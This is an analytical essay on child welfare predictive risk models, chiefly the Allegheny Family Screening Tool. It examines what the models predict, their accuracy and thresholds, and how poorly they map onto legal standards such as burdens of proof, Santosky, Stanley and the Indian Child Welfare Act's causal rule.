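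The developers used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 features, or possible predictors, to build two models. One predicted whether a child would be placed in foster care within two years. The other predicted whether a child whose referral the county had screened out would be referred again within two years. The screener saw only the highest score that any child in the referral had received from either model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15.

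The two events relate differently to the county's own decisions. Among children referred from 2010 to 2014, 53% of those the county screened out were referred again within two years, compared with 45% of those it screened in. Foster care placement was less common among children screened out (5%) than among those screened in (13%). Screeners may have been good at picking out the serious cases. Removal also usually follows an investigation, so a child the county screened out was less likely to enter care, whatever was happening at home.

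In December 2018 a second version replaced the first, and the developers dropped re-referral. Their reasons were good, and they show that an event can be easy to record and still be a poor proxy for harm. A high re-referral score could come from a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling the hotline. Reporting is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future reports would carry that disproportion forward. Screeners found that calls with high re-referral scores often did not seem to need an investigation. When the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral score added nothing to the placement score.

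The second version also used the caller's allegations. In the first version, reports of a missed dentist appointment and of a toddler left alone overnight would have produced the same score if the families' records matched. The developers added birth records and removed public benefits data, whose format had changed. They also removed most of the behavioral health fields for a similar reason, though the third version again has features for specific diagnoses. These changes were partly data maintenance, but they also changed which families the model rated as risky.

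To fit the second version, the developers used the LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of less useful predictors to zero. It kept 126 of the 451 predictors. They trained the model only on records of children whom the county had screened in, which were 45,801 of the 82,211 records. This avoided treating a child as safe just because nobody had investigated. It also means that the tool estimates the chance of removal after an investigation, while screeners use that estimate to decide whether to investigate. The model had few outcomes to learn from for the kinds of calls that screeners nearly always close.

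### The case for predicting removal

In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the target as "safety issues so significant that a judge will order a child to be removed". The developers acknowledge that this differs from maltreatment. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine, and they call it a valid concern that such models may predict the system's response instead of the underlying danger.

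A model builder has to choose an outcome to predict, and removing a child from the home has advantages as that outcome. It is serious, a judge must agree to it, and a parent in a custody dispute cannot cause it just by making a report. The obvious alternative is a substantiated finding of maltreatment, which Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein used in a model for children born in New Zealand in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*. This target seems closer to the legal definition, but only an investigated report can lead to such a finding, and the target counts minor neglect the same as a broken arm.

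Removal and maltreatment can each occur without the other. Texas law expressly provides that it is not neglect for a parent to refuse to take home a child with a severe emotional disturbance if the parent has tried everything and cannot obtain the mental health care that would keep the family safe. The child still goes into state care, so a removal model would record a "yes". *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) includes the opposite case, in which a caseworker concludes that someone sexually abused a child but that the main caregiver has acted to protect the child, who is no longer in danger. If the child stays at home, a removal model records a "no" despite the grave abuse.

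The Allegheny developers linked their risk scores to records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use, to check that the scores reflected more than the agency's habits. Hospital visits are a useful test because they do not depend on a caseworker's decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children in high-risk referrals, about a quarter of the total, with all the others. The odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high in the high-risk group. The odds were 1.46 times as high for injuries classified as abuse and 1.71 times as high for suicide-related visits. They also looked at cancer as a control, since abuse does not cause it. The odds were 1.23 times as high, with a margin of error wide enough to include no difference.

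This is good evidence that the score carries some information about children's safety. The developers also conclude that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only, but the results do not support this. If the score singled out abuse, its association with abusive injuries should be stronger than its association with injuries in general, but it was weaker. The placebo test also failed for non-Black children, whose cancer figure was 1.68, with a margin of error entirely above 1. One explanation is that the score partly measures hardship or ill health, which can lead to many kinds of hospital visits.

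Hospital records are also a poor check on the kind of case the tool handles. Reports of abuse and severe neglect bypass the tool, and many of the remaining reports concern food, supervision, school or the state of the home. A child who goes hungry for a year may never visit an emergency room because of it.

### Accuracy at predicting what agencies do

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts removal, this is the chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom no court removed. Random scores would give 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%. The developers first reported an AUC of 77% to 78% for the Allegheny placement model. They later found that this was too high because some children in the training data had siblings in the test data, so they had partly tested the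 model on families it had been fitted to. The second version, which they tested on separate families, reached 76%.

Supporters of predictive models often point to California, where researchers built a similar model from child protection records alone. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept* compares it with the Structured Decision Making risk form, which the state has used since 1998. Of the 7% of children with the highest scores from the model, 74.9% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equal-sized group that the form had rated very high risk. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services adds that 29.5% of the model's group had three more referrals, compared with 12.7% of the form's group, and 33.0% had a substantiated allegation, compared with 12.8%.

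The model did much better on all three measures, and it is the better tool for predicting which families an agency will still be dealing with in two years. But all three measures are events that agencies and courts produce. A model that accurately predicted which families judges tend to break up would do very well on this test, even if the judges were removing the wrong children. Oddly, more than twice as many children in the model's top group entered foster care as had a substantiated allegation. That may come from how the researchers counted later allegations, but it is still a reason not to treat either event as a measure of maltreatment.

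A model with a different target can perform much worse. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) reports an AUC of 62% for a model that used only health insurance claims to predict abuse and neglect among children aged ten and under. The model flagged 98.5% of the maltreated children, but also about nine in ten of the others. The paper contrasts this AUC with 78% for the Allegheny tool and suggests that more data would help. It probably would, because claims contain much less information about a family than a county's records do. The targets could also explain some of the difference, since records of an agency's past contact with families should make that agency's next actions easier to predict. The two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

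### Two groups with the same rate of harm

Arithmetic shows how far a removal score can stray from the risk of harm without containing any error. Take two groups of 10,000 children, perhaps from districts with different investigators and judges. In each group, 10% of the children suffer serious harm. In group A, courts remove 60% of the harmed children and 5% of the unharmed. In group B, they remove 30% and 2%. The chance of removal in each group is:

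P(removal) = P(harm) × P(removal if harmed) + P(no harm) × P(removal if unharmed)

For group A this is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.105, and for group B it is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmed, and a court removes them | 600 | 300 |
| Unharmed, and a court removes them | 450 | 180 |
| All removals | 1,050 (10.5%) | 480 (4.8%) |
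| Harmed, and they stay at home | 400 | 700 |

A perfectly calibrated model of removal would give children in group A an average score of 10.5% and those in group B 4.8%. Its test results would reveal no problem, because those are the true rates of removal. Yet children in both groups are equally likely to suffer harm. If the county investigated the highest scores first, it would concentrate on group A, although group B has 700 harmed children still at home and group A has 400.

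The gap could also widen without any change in harm. Suppose the extra investigations in group A lead courts there to remove 70% of harmed children and 7% of unharmed ones. The removal rate rises to 13.3%, and the next version of the model, trained on the new records, will score group A higher still. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's 2023 audit of the Allegheny tool, warns about this feedback loop. Because the tool influences the future agency actions it predicts, it is hard to say what would count as an "error".

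Comparing scores with hospital injuries could expose such a gap, but only if the researchers compared the two groups directly. Within each group, children with higher scores might well have more injuries, so a study that pooled everyone could find a clear correlation and miss that a score of 8% means something different in each district.

In late 2026, Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The page mentions no change in what the model predicts, so this wording is probably an attempt at plain language. A reader who applied that description to the scores in the example would wrongly conclude that children in group A were more than twice as likely to suffer harm.

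### The family's history and its present situation

The critics' other main complaint is that a tool built on past records draws attention away from what is happening in the home now. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that risk used to depend on a family's own circumstances, but with predictive models it depends on how people with similar characteristics fared in earlier cases. In their study of caseworkers' notes, Saxena and colleagues cite earlier research that found a mismatch of this kind in Allegheny, where screeners relied more on the particular family's context than on the risk the tool had calculated from administrative data.

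The ACLU auditors examined features that record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A parent cannot remove such a record by living differently. When the auditors retrained the model without these lifetime features, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. They found much the same when they left out the behavioral health data. The county could have dropped the lifetime features with almost no loss of accuracy, so keeping them was a policy choice. The audit covered a variant of the model's second version, and the county had not commented on the findings when the ACLU published them.

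The auditors also question using one score for a whole household. They imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The report is about the youngest, but the oldest child's score places the whole family in the group that the county investigates by default. The county would answer that its staff have to consider every child in the home, which was its policy before the tool existed. Considering every child makes sense in an investigation, but the screener's first question is about the allegation involving the five-year-old.

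A related objection is that the models mostly leave out a family's strengths. In their 2020 review, Saxena and colleagues found that 15 of the 28 risk models used parents' problems as predictors, while only three used the child's strengths. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) traces this to the choice of target, because a builder who sets out to predict maltreatment will collect facts about what is wrong with a family. A grandmother who could take the seven-year-old at night would be relevant to whether the child is in danger, but the data is unlikely to include her.

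Going back to manual forms would not solve this. Saxena and colleagues studied about 2,000 cases from Washington State in which caseworkers had filled in a risk form and also written notes. The form asked workers to rate how well the parents cooperated with the agency, and this rating was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. But a parent's cooperation partly depends on the caseworker. The forms also missed risks that the same workers had described in their notes. They showed no economic hardship risk in 27% of the cases where the notes described one, and no risk from an unsafe home in 31.5% of the cases where the notes did. A builder who used data like these to encode a poverty exclusion would misclassify many families before fitting any model.

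### What survives of the definition

The table compares the second version of the Allegheny model with the parts of the CAPTA definition and with the poverty exclusion that many states add.

| Legal requirement | Nearest thing in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A recent event | The current report, plus history from any date | Distorted |
| An act or failure to act | The type of allegation, which other predictors can outweigh | Distorted |
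| By a parent or caretaker | Records on the alleged perpetrator and others, with no required relationship | Lost |
| That causes the harm or risk | None | Lost |
| Serious harm | Court-ordered removal | Distorted |
| Or an imminent risk of it | Removal at any time in the next two years | Distorted |
| Not due to financial inability | None | Lost |

Imminence is the easiest of these to misread, because both the statute and the score concern the future. A child who is very likely to enter foster care within two years may be safe tonight. If a single event puts a child in danger tonight and the family has no records, that child's score could be low.

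Some of the losses are avoidable. The intake form normally identifies the alleged perpetrator, so a program could apply the requirement that this person be a parent or caretaker in full, before anyone looks at a score. A poverty exclusion is harder to encode because someone has to ask why there was no food and whether the parent had refused help. An agency could add both questions to the hotline script and record the answers, but it could not recover the answers for the referrals from 2010 to 2014.

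Allegheny County already protects one legal requirement in this way. State law requires reports of abuse or severe neglect to go straight to an investigator, so no score can screen them out.

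## Turning burdens of proof into score thresholds

Legal burdens of proof can't be matched directly with risk scores because the two measure different things, even though both can be expressed as percentages. Lawyers often explain "preponderance of the evidence" as a better than 50% chance that a claim is true, which makes a burden of proof look easier to encode than a definition of neglect. The reasoning behind the burdens is still useful for setting a threshold because it starts from the damage that each kind of mistake does.

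### Santosky v. Kramer

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982). In November 1973 Ulster County, New York, removed Tina Santosky from her parents, John and Annie, after incidents of neglect. About ten months later it removed her brother, John III. Annie gave birth to a third child, Jed, on the same day, and the county put him in foster care when he was three days old. In 1976 the county asked a court to end the parents' rights and lost. It tried again in 1978. This time the judge accepted that the parents had kept in contact but called their visits "at best superficial", and found that even with public help they could not plan for their children's future. The couple had two more children, whom the state took no action to remove. The county's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the Santoskys were unfit to raise the three older children but not the two younger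 ones.

New York allowed a judge to find "permanent neglect" on a preponderance of the evidence, the standard of proof in ordinary lawsuits over money. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence. Thirty-five states already required more than a preponderance, and New York required clear and convincing evidence for some traffic infractions.

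The majority thought mistakes were likely in these trials because the legal terms are vague enough for judges to apply their own values, and many of the parents are poor. The agency has more money and easier access to experts. It also controls the visits and services that later become evidence. If it loses, it can file again, as Ulster County did.

The Court then compared the two possible mistakes. If a judge wrongly refuses to end a parent's rights, the child usually stays in foster care, because the judge does not have to send the child home. The Court called this "an uneasy status quo". If a judge wrongly ends those rights, the family is permanently broken up. A preponderance standard treats these mistakes as nearly equal. New York's appeals court had defended it as a fair balance between parent and child, but the majority answered that a child also loses something when a court wrongly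 cuts off a fit parent. Until the state proves unfitness, the state and the parents share the risk of error.

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters, would have judged New York's procedures as a whole, including the free lawyers, the separate hearings and the years of help the state had offered. The uneasy status quo may also be less mild than the majority supposed. Jed was four when the county filed its second petition and had spent his whole life in foster care. Someone who thinks waiting does a child grave harm will want a lower burden of proof than the majority did, even if they agree with the rest of its reasoning.

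### The burden at each stage

The burden of proof generally rises as the state's action becomes more drastic. States word their standards differently, and the Indian Child Welfare Act sets stricter burdens for the children it covers.

| Stage | Question | Usual burden |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline call | Would the alleged facts, if true, meet the state's definition? | None |
| Emergency removal | Is the child in immediate danger? | Reasonable cause, probable cause or similar |
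| Adjudication | Did the abuse or neglect happen? | Preponderance in many states, clear and convincing evidence in others |
| Termination: grounds | Is the parent unfit? | At least clear and convincing evidence |
| Termination: best interests | Would ending the parent's rights serve the child? | Preponderance or clear and convincing evidence, depending on the state |

A state may also use two burdens at what looks like a single stage. In California, a judge needs only a preponderance of the evidence to find that a child was neglected, but needs clear and convincing evidence to then remove the child from the parents' custody.

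States differ most openly on best interests, because *Santosky* did not fix a burden for that question. Texas requires clear and convincing evidence of both a ground for termination and the child's best interests. The supreme courts of Illinois, in *In re D.T.* (2004), and Arizona, in *Kent K. v. Bobby M.* (2005), adopted a preponderance standard for best interests. Their position follows fairly naturally from *Santosky*, which allows a court to treat the interests of parent and child as opposed once the state has proved unfitness. A mistake in either direction may then do about equal harm. A vendor that sold the same "termination threshold" to Texas and Arizona would misstate the law in at least one of them.

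### The cost of each mistake

The comparison of mistakes in *Santosky* has a simple mathematical form, which the legal scholar John Kaplan set out for trials in 1968. Let p be the probability that the fact justifying the state's action is true. Let C1 be the cost of acting when it is false, and C2 the cost of not acting when it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because it is a mistake only if the fact is false. Not acting has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is the better choice when

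(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and so

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongly acting is three times as bad, it is 0.75. If wrongly not acting is nine times as bad, it is 0.1, so it makes sense to act on a 10% chance.

Courts have not fixed such numbers for child welfare cases. The majority in *Santosky* said only that clear and convincing evidence conveys the right degree of "subjective certainty". But in *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a criminal sentencing case, Judge Jack Weinstein published numbers from a survey of judges in one federal district in New York. The table gives the range of their answers and the cost ratio each implies.

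| Burden | Judges' estimates | Implied ratio of C1 to C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Just over 50% | About 1 to 1 |
| Clear and convincing | 60% to 75% | 1.5 to 1, up to 3 to 1 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 76% to 95% | About 3 to 1, up to 19 to 1 |

The ranges are wide for a small group of judges working in the same courthouses, and some judges would not put a number on clear and convincing evidence. A programmer who set the threshold for "clear and convincing" at 0.75 would be using the strictest answer in the survey.

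Several scholars have objected to turning burdens of proof into numerical thresholds. Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that a legal system should not announce how many wrongful convictions it will accept. Louis Kaplow argued in 2012 that the best burden of proof also depends on how people behave before any case begins. In child welfare, a mother who fears an investigation may stop asking for help with food, and that harm does not appear in any case file.

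L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in 1977 that a percentage threshold also causes problems when a claim has more than one element. The county in *Santosky* had to prove, among other things, that it had made diligent efforts to help the family, and that the parents had failed for more than a year to keep in contact or to plan for the children. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of each element and the two are independent. If clear and convincing means 75%, the county has proved both. But the chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which is below the threshold. Courts ordinarily apply the burden element by element, so the county would win, but it would lose under a program that applied one threshold to the whole case.

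### What a score of 20 means

A score of 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a rank and does not mean that anything is 95% or 100% certain. The developers sorted the children in their 2010–2014 records by predicted chance of removal and cut the list into twenty equal bands, so a child who scores 20 has a predicted chance that would have fallen in the top 5% of those records. The number of bands has no legal meaning. The ACLU auditors point out that Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), a team that included some of the tool's developers, called the choice of twenty "not a principled decision".

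In the developers' test data for the second version, about 55% of children who scored 20, the top band, entered foster care within two years, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues. The ACLU audit, citing earlier work on the tool, puts the figure at less than 50%. For the wider group that the county treats as high risk, the developers give 47.6% in their table and around 43% in their text.

Compared with the judges' estimates, 55% would just pass the preponderance test but fail the clear and convincing evidence test. The ACLU's figure would fail both. Most readers would probably expect a tool's highest possible score to correspond to a higher percentage.

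The 55% also applies only to children the county had investigated, and it reflects how readily courts removed children a decade or more ago. If judges have since become less willing to remove children, a score of 20 would now mean a lower chance of removal, even though the displayed score would be the same.

A more basic problem with reading the score as proof is that the judge at an adjudication must decide how likely it is that, for example, a parent left a seven-year-old alone at night last month. Even an accurate forecast of removal does not measure that likelihood. A judge who counted the score as evidence for removal would also be relying on a forecast of what judges do. A threshold on the score therefore distorts the burden of proof, even when set at exactly the right percentage.

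Allegheny County has avoided the worst of this by keeping the score out of court. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that only call screeners and their supervisors see the score, not investigators or courts. The county said then that it was considering wider uses, including whether the score could replace the state-required risk assessment. By 2024 it was still withholding the score from investigators and caseworkers.

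### No burden at the hotline

The county does use the score at the hotline, but there is no burden of proof to encode at that stage. Chouldechova and colleagues describe screening as a matter of local practice and note that workers often decide without visiting or speaking to the family. In Pennsylvania, screeners generally have discretion over reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, according to Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

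It would make little sense to use a court's burden of proof as the threshold for screening reports. If screeners investigated only families with a better than even chance of losing a child, they would close nearly every report, since the rate is just under 50% even in the county's high-risk group. An investigation is meant to find out whether something is wrong, so it has to start with weaker evidence than a court needs to reach a decision.

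The cost rule works better at this stage, provided that the agency is clear about which mistakes it is counting. A hotline score that is too high leads by itself at most to an unnecessary investigation, and a family is unjustly separated only if an investigator and then a judge also make mistakes. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares two of the county's models, skips these steps when it describes the stakes of a wrong hotline score as unjust separation of a family or severe harm to a child, including death. C1 at the hotline is therefore the fear, stigma and lost time of an investigation, plus a small chance of unjust separation. That is still much higher than C1 for the county's other model, Hello Baby, which selects families for an offer of support that they can decline.

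C2 needs a correction too, because an investigation does not always prevent the harm. If an agency thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. But if an investigation would prevent only a third of the harm, C2 falls from nine to three, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. An agency therefore cannot work out its threshold without knowing how much harm its investigations prevent, even if it knows its model's accuracy.

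### Allegheny County's two default rules

Allegheny County has two thresholds, which it calls protocols. Its Department of Human Services described them in 2024 as follows.

| Protocol | Highest score in the household | Children's ages | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | Investigate |
| Low risk | 1 to 12 | All 7 or over | Close the report |
| None | Any other combination | | No default; the screener sees the score |

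Under either protocol, the screener sees a label instead of a number, and a supervisor can override the default. If the teacher's call about the hungry seven-year-old scores 17, neither protocol applies, so the screener sees the number and has to judge the call. At 18, the software selects an investigation by default. At 12, it selects closing the report if there is no younger child in the home. If the child were six, it would leave the choice to the screener at the same score.

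The share of families above a threshold can differ from the share of children above it. The scale was built so that about 15% of children in the original records score 18 or more. But when the second version was introduced, 24% of referrals met the high-risk protocol, because a family with three children has three chances to reach 18.

The age conditions make some sense under the cost rule. A toddler cannot call for help or walk to a neighbor's house, so mistakenly closing the report is likely to do more harm, and the default to close should be harder to trigger. But the published papers are inconsistent about the age cutoffs. Vaithianathan and colleagues define the high-risk group as including a child "age 16 years or younger", while the message on the screener's display refers to children under 16. A household whose only child is 16 would get the high-risk default under the first wording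 but not the second.

Defaults matter even when staff are free to ignore them. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 20,000 children referred after the second version was fully in place with about 31,000 referred before the county had any tool. The chance of an investigation rose by about two percentage points, nearly all of it among children under the high-risk protocol. Among the families investigated, the share whom the county then accepted for services fell by eight points. The new threshold may have sent investigators to more families who did not need them, but the study cannot separate this effect from other causes. Acceptance also fell for the severe reports that bypass the tool, the county changed other policies over the same years, and the later period included the start of the COVID-19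 pandemic.

### Who set the lines, and at what cost ratio

County officials, rather than a statute or court decision, set the thresholds. The 2024 summary attributes changes in them to the county's leadership, with input from frontline staff and the county's own data. In 2019, the low-risk default applied only to scores of 10 or less in homes where every child was at least 12, which was about 4% of referrals. Raising the maximum score to 12 and lowering the minimum age to 7 extended the default to many more families, without any change in Pennsylvania's definition of neglect.

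The county has explained its thresholds, but the 2019 answers do not include a cost ratio. For the first version, the county chose the "mandatory" investigation threshold to capture as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. Investigating every family would also meet that goal, so somebody must have decided (C1), whether or not anyone wrote it down, that a lower threshold would mean too many investigations.

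In the developers' test data, 47.6% of high-risk referrals ended with a child in foster care, compared with 7.6% of referrals under the original low-risk line. If the county were following the cost rule with removal as the event that matters, its threshold would lie roughly between those two averages. A missed case would then count 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary investigation at a threshold of 47.6%, and about 12 times as much at 7.6%. That range allows very different policies, and the county has never had to say which one it holds.

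The range also depends on counting removal as the event to catch. If the county cares most about deaths and near-deaths, the probabilities are far smaller. Vaithianathan and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the score was associated with about 0.074 more fatal or near-fatal incidents per 1,000 children, a difference of roughly 1.4 per 1,000 between scores of 1 and 20. Suppose the chance for a child who scores 20 is 2 in 1,000. Investigating on that ground alone would be worthwhile only if missing such a case were at least 499 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. Many people would accept that ratio for a child's life, but they would then have to explain why the threshold should be 18, since a slightly higher ratio would justify investigating children with lower scores too.

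Before the tool, screeners had no stated ratio either. The county reports that they investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1% led to a placement within two years, and closed a quarter of the reports that the model would have sent for investigation. The arbitrariness therefore predates the tool, and critics can at least challenge a published threshold. But a threshold can also draw attention away from the legal question. In 2019 the county wrote that it wanted to move its staff from an "allegation-only focus" to a greater understanding of latent risk. It acknowledged that many high-risk referrals involved older children and allegations that did not feel like abuse or neglect to the screeners. Because the hospital records still pointed to a higher risk of injury, the county was considering how to get these children help outside the child welfare system, although the protocol's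 default for them was still an investigation.

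## Individual proof and causation

Allegheny County bases a family's score on what happened to other families with similar records. But before a court separates a parent and child for long, the state ordinarily has to prove something about that particular parent, and it can't do that by showing how often similar parents lose their children, or even how often they harm them.

### Stanley v. Illinois

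In *Stanley v. Illinois* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a state law that did not require this proof for unmarried fathers. Peter and Joan Stanley lived together on and off for 18 years, had three children and never married. When Joan died, Illinois declared two of the children wards of the state and placed them with court-appointed guardians. The state could take children from married or divorced fathers, or from unmarried mothers, only after a hearing and proof of neglect. But the statute's definition of "parents" left out unmarried fathers, so the state only had to show that Stanley had not married the children's mother.

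A program could apply that rule perfectly, because the rule depends on only two facts, the mother's death and the lack of a marriage, and public records normally contain both. The problem was that the rule didn't require Illinois to consider whether the father was fit, although the state considered fitness for every other parent.

Illinois argued that unmarried fathers generally took little interest in their children. The Court was willing to suppose that most unmarried fathers were neglectful and that Stanley might be too. But some are good parents, and Illinois had given Stanley no chance to show that he was one. "Procedure by presumption is always cheaper and easier than individualized determination," the Court wrote, but it held that convenience did not justify breaking up a family without a hearing. It also thought the extra hearings would cost little, because fathers who did not care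 about their children would not ask for them.

The Court relied on *Bell v. Burson*, a case from the previous year about Georgia's practice of suspending drivers' licenses after accidents without considering fault. Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether the individual driver was at fault, even if most drivers who have accidents are.

Chief Justice Burger dissented, joined by Justice Blackmun. He found no presumption of unfitness in the Illinois statute, and he objected that nobody had raised the due process question in the state courts. He also defended the generalization itself, writing that unmarried mothers generally protect their children more dependably than unmarried fathers do, and that a legislature may act on such a pattern despite exceptions. He based this claim on "centuries of human experience" rather than data. A modern model could measure the difference, but that would not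 have saved the Illinois rule, because the majority had already assumed that the generalization might be true.

An agency would violate *Stanley* if it used a score in place of a hearing on fitness, but the decision does not ban statistics from child welfare. Illinois had made one fact conclusive and refused to hold such a hearing. The decision does not address what evidence a judge may consider at the hearing or which hotline calls an agency may investigate.

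### The Indian Child Welfare Act

The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 sets stricter requirements for state court cases involving Indian children. Congress passed it after finding that agencies were breaking up an alarmingly high percentage of Indian families, often without good reason. The Act covers unmarried children under 18 who are members of a tribe, or who are eligible for membership and have a biological parent who is a member.

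Under the Indian Child Welfare Act, a party that wants to place an Indian child in foster care or end a parent's rights must first satisfy the court that "active efforts" to keep the family together have failed (text of the Act in Native American Rights Fund, *Topic 13. Termination of parental rights*). Federal regulations define these efforts as thorough and timely help with the steps of the case plan, including help getting whatever the parent needs to complete it (eCFR, *Indian Child Welfare Act*).

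The state must then prove that staying with the parent is likely to cause the child serious emotional or physical damage. It must prove this by clear and convincing evidence for foster care and beyond a reasonable doubt for termination, which is stricter than the minimum in *Santosky*. At either stage, the evidence must include testimony from a qualified expert witness.

The Act requires the state to prove a forecast, that serious damage is likely. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, the judge at a termination trial must have no reasonable doubt that the chance of serious damage is above 50%. A chance of 60% would be enough if the judge had no reasonable doubt about that estimate, but a model's estimate of 96% would not be enough if the judge had good reason to distrust the model. An accurate and well-tested model of harm might therefore seem well suited to proving what the Act requires.

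The regulation's causal rule prevents this. The state must show that specific conditions in the home are likely to cause the damage to the specific child in the case. Without that link, the state cannot meet either burden with evidence that shows only poverty, isolation, single parenthood, the custodian's age, crowded or inadequate housing, substance abuse or nonconforming social behavior.

Several people objected to this list when the Department of the Interior proposed it. The Federal Register's *Indian Child Welfare Act Proceedings* (2016) records one commenter's fear that, when both parents were using and producing drugs, someone could argue that the evidence showed only substance abuse and bad housing. The Department answered that a court may rely on any listed condition that is causing the likely harm. A parent's drug use can therefore justify removal if the state shows how it endangers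 the child.

The federal guidelines, as reproduced in the Children & Family Services Training Center's *Adjudication of Involuntary Proceedings*, are looser in one place, where they call for a "demonstrated correlation" between conditions in the home and a threat to the specific child. A correlation describes many families and cannot be demonstrated for one child alone, but a builder could still seize on the phrase because models are good at finding correlations. The phrase is probably just careless wording, since the same guidelines also require conditions that are likely to "result in" damage.

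The expert witness requirement would also be hard to meet with a model. The expert must be able to testify about the likely effect of this parent's custody on this child, and normally about the social and cultural standards of the child's tribe. The guidelines recommend someone who has met the parents and watched them with the child. The social worker regularly assigned to the child cannot serve as the expert, because Congress wanted courts to hear from someone outside the agency seeking the order. A data scientist could explain how the agency's model works, but that testimony would mostly concern other families, and the model would have been trained on the agency's own records.

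### The federal list and a model's predictors

Many conditions on the federal list resemble the predictors that model builders look for. *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing* (Glaberson, 2024) identifies the main data sources for risk models as child welfare, criminal justice, public benefits and services such as hospitals. The table shows how these records, together with birth records, could bring the listed conditions into a score.

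| Condition on the federal list | Record that could represent it |
|---|---|
| Poverty | Public benefits |
| Single parenthood or the custodian's age | Birth records |
| Substance abuse | Drug treatment, drug arrests, hospital visits |
| Crowded or inadequate housing | Earlier reports about the home |
| Isolation or nonconforming social behavior | No obvious record |

Different versions of the Allegheny tool have used public benefits data and birth records. No rule forbids using these data in hotline screening, because the regulation governs only what a court may treat as proof. But a logistic regression uses these facts in the same way the regulation forbids a court to use them.

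In the invented model, a baseline of −3 gives a family with no risk factors a probability of about 5%. If the model adds 0.5 for public benefits, 0.3 for a single parent, 0.6 for a parent under 20 and 0.8 for past drug treatment, a family with all four gets −3 + 2.2 = −0.8, or about 31%. That is more than six times the probability for a family with none, although the model has no information about what happens in the home. The state could not argue that four listed conditions together are sufficient proof when one alone is not, because the regulation requires the causal link for every foster care placement and every termination.

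The weights also do not measure causes. A record of receiving public benefits might predict removal because poverty strains families, because families on benefits meet more people who report them, or because judges view poor homes less favorably. Any of these causes could produce the same weight.

A risk score can stay the same even after the agency removes the condition that causes the danger. If the agency paid someone to stay with the seven-year-old at night, the child would no longer be alone. The mother's age, benefits record and earlier referrals would not change, so a score based on them would not change either.

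Better statistics would solve only part of the problem. Researchers might be able to estimate how much a parent's drug use raises the risk to children on average, but that average would cover both homes where the drugs are locked away and homes where a toddler can reach them. The court has to know which kind of home this child lives in. A risk model of this type has no equivalent of the causal rule, so the rule is lost when the law is encoded.

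The Act survived a major constitutional challenge in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). The Court did not decide whether the Act's placement preferences violate equal protection, because the challengers lacked standing. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring, called the issue serious and noted that it could still arise in individual foster care and adoption cases. The causal rule was still in the federal regulations in August 2026. A later ruling against the Act might remove it, but would not necessarily affect causal tests that states have put into their general child welfare laws.

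### Washington's causal test

Washington State's Keeping Families Together Act, which passed in 2021 and took effect in 2023, sets such a test for the hearing that a court must hold within 72 hours of a removal, excluding weekends and holidays. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 13.34.065 Shelter care* requires the judge to send the child home unless one of a few exceptions applies. The main exception applies when removal is necessary to prevent imminent physical harm from abuse or neglect and the evidence shows a causal relationship between particular conditions in the home and that harm.

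The statute lists conditions that do not by themselves amount to imminent physical harm. The list includes every condition on the federal list, plus prenatal drug or alcohol exposure, mental illness, and a disability or special needs in the parent or child. The judge must also find that the harm the child faces at home outweighs the harm of removal. A risk score, at best, estimates only the harm at home.

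In Washington, the judge needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the conditions are met, but the danger must be physical and imminent. The federal rule for Indian children requires much stronger evidence for foster care, but it covers a wider range of harm, which need not be imminent. An agency could not adapt a model to Washington's law by raising the model's threshold, because that would pick out families with more risk factors, not necessarily families in which a child is about to be injured.

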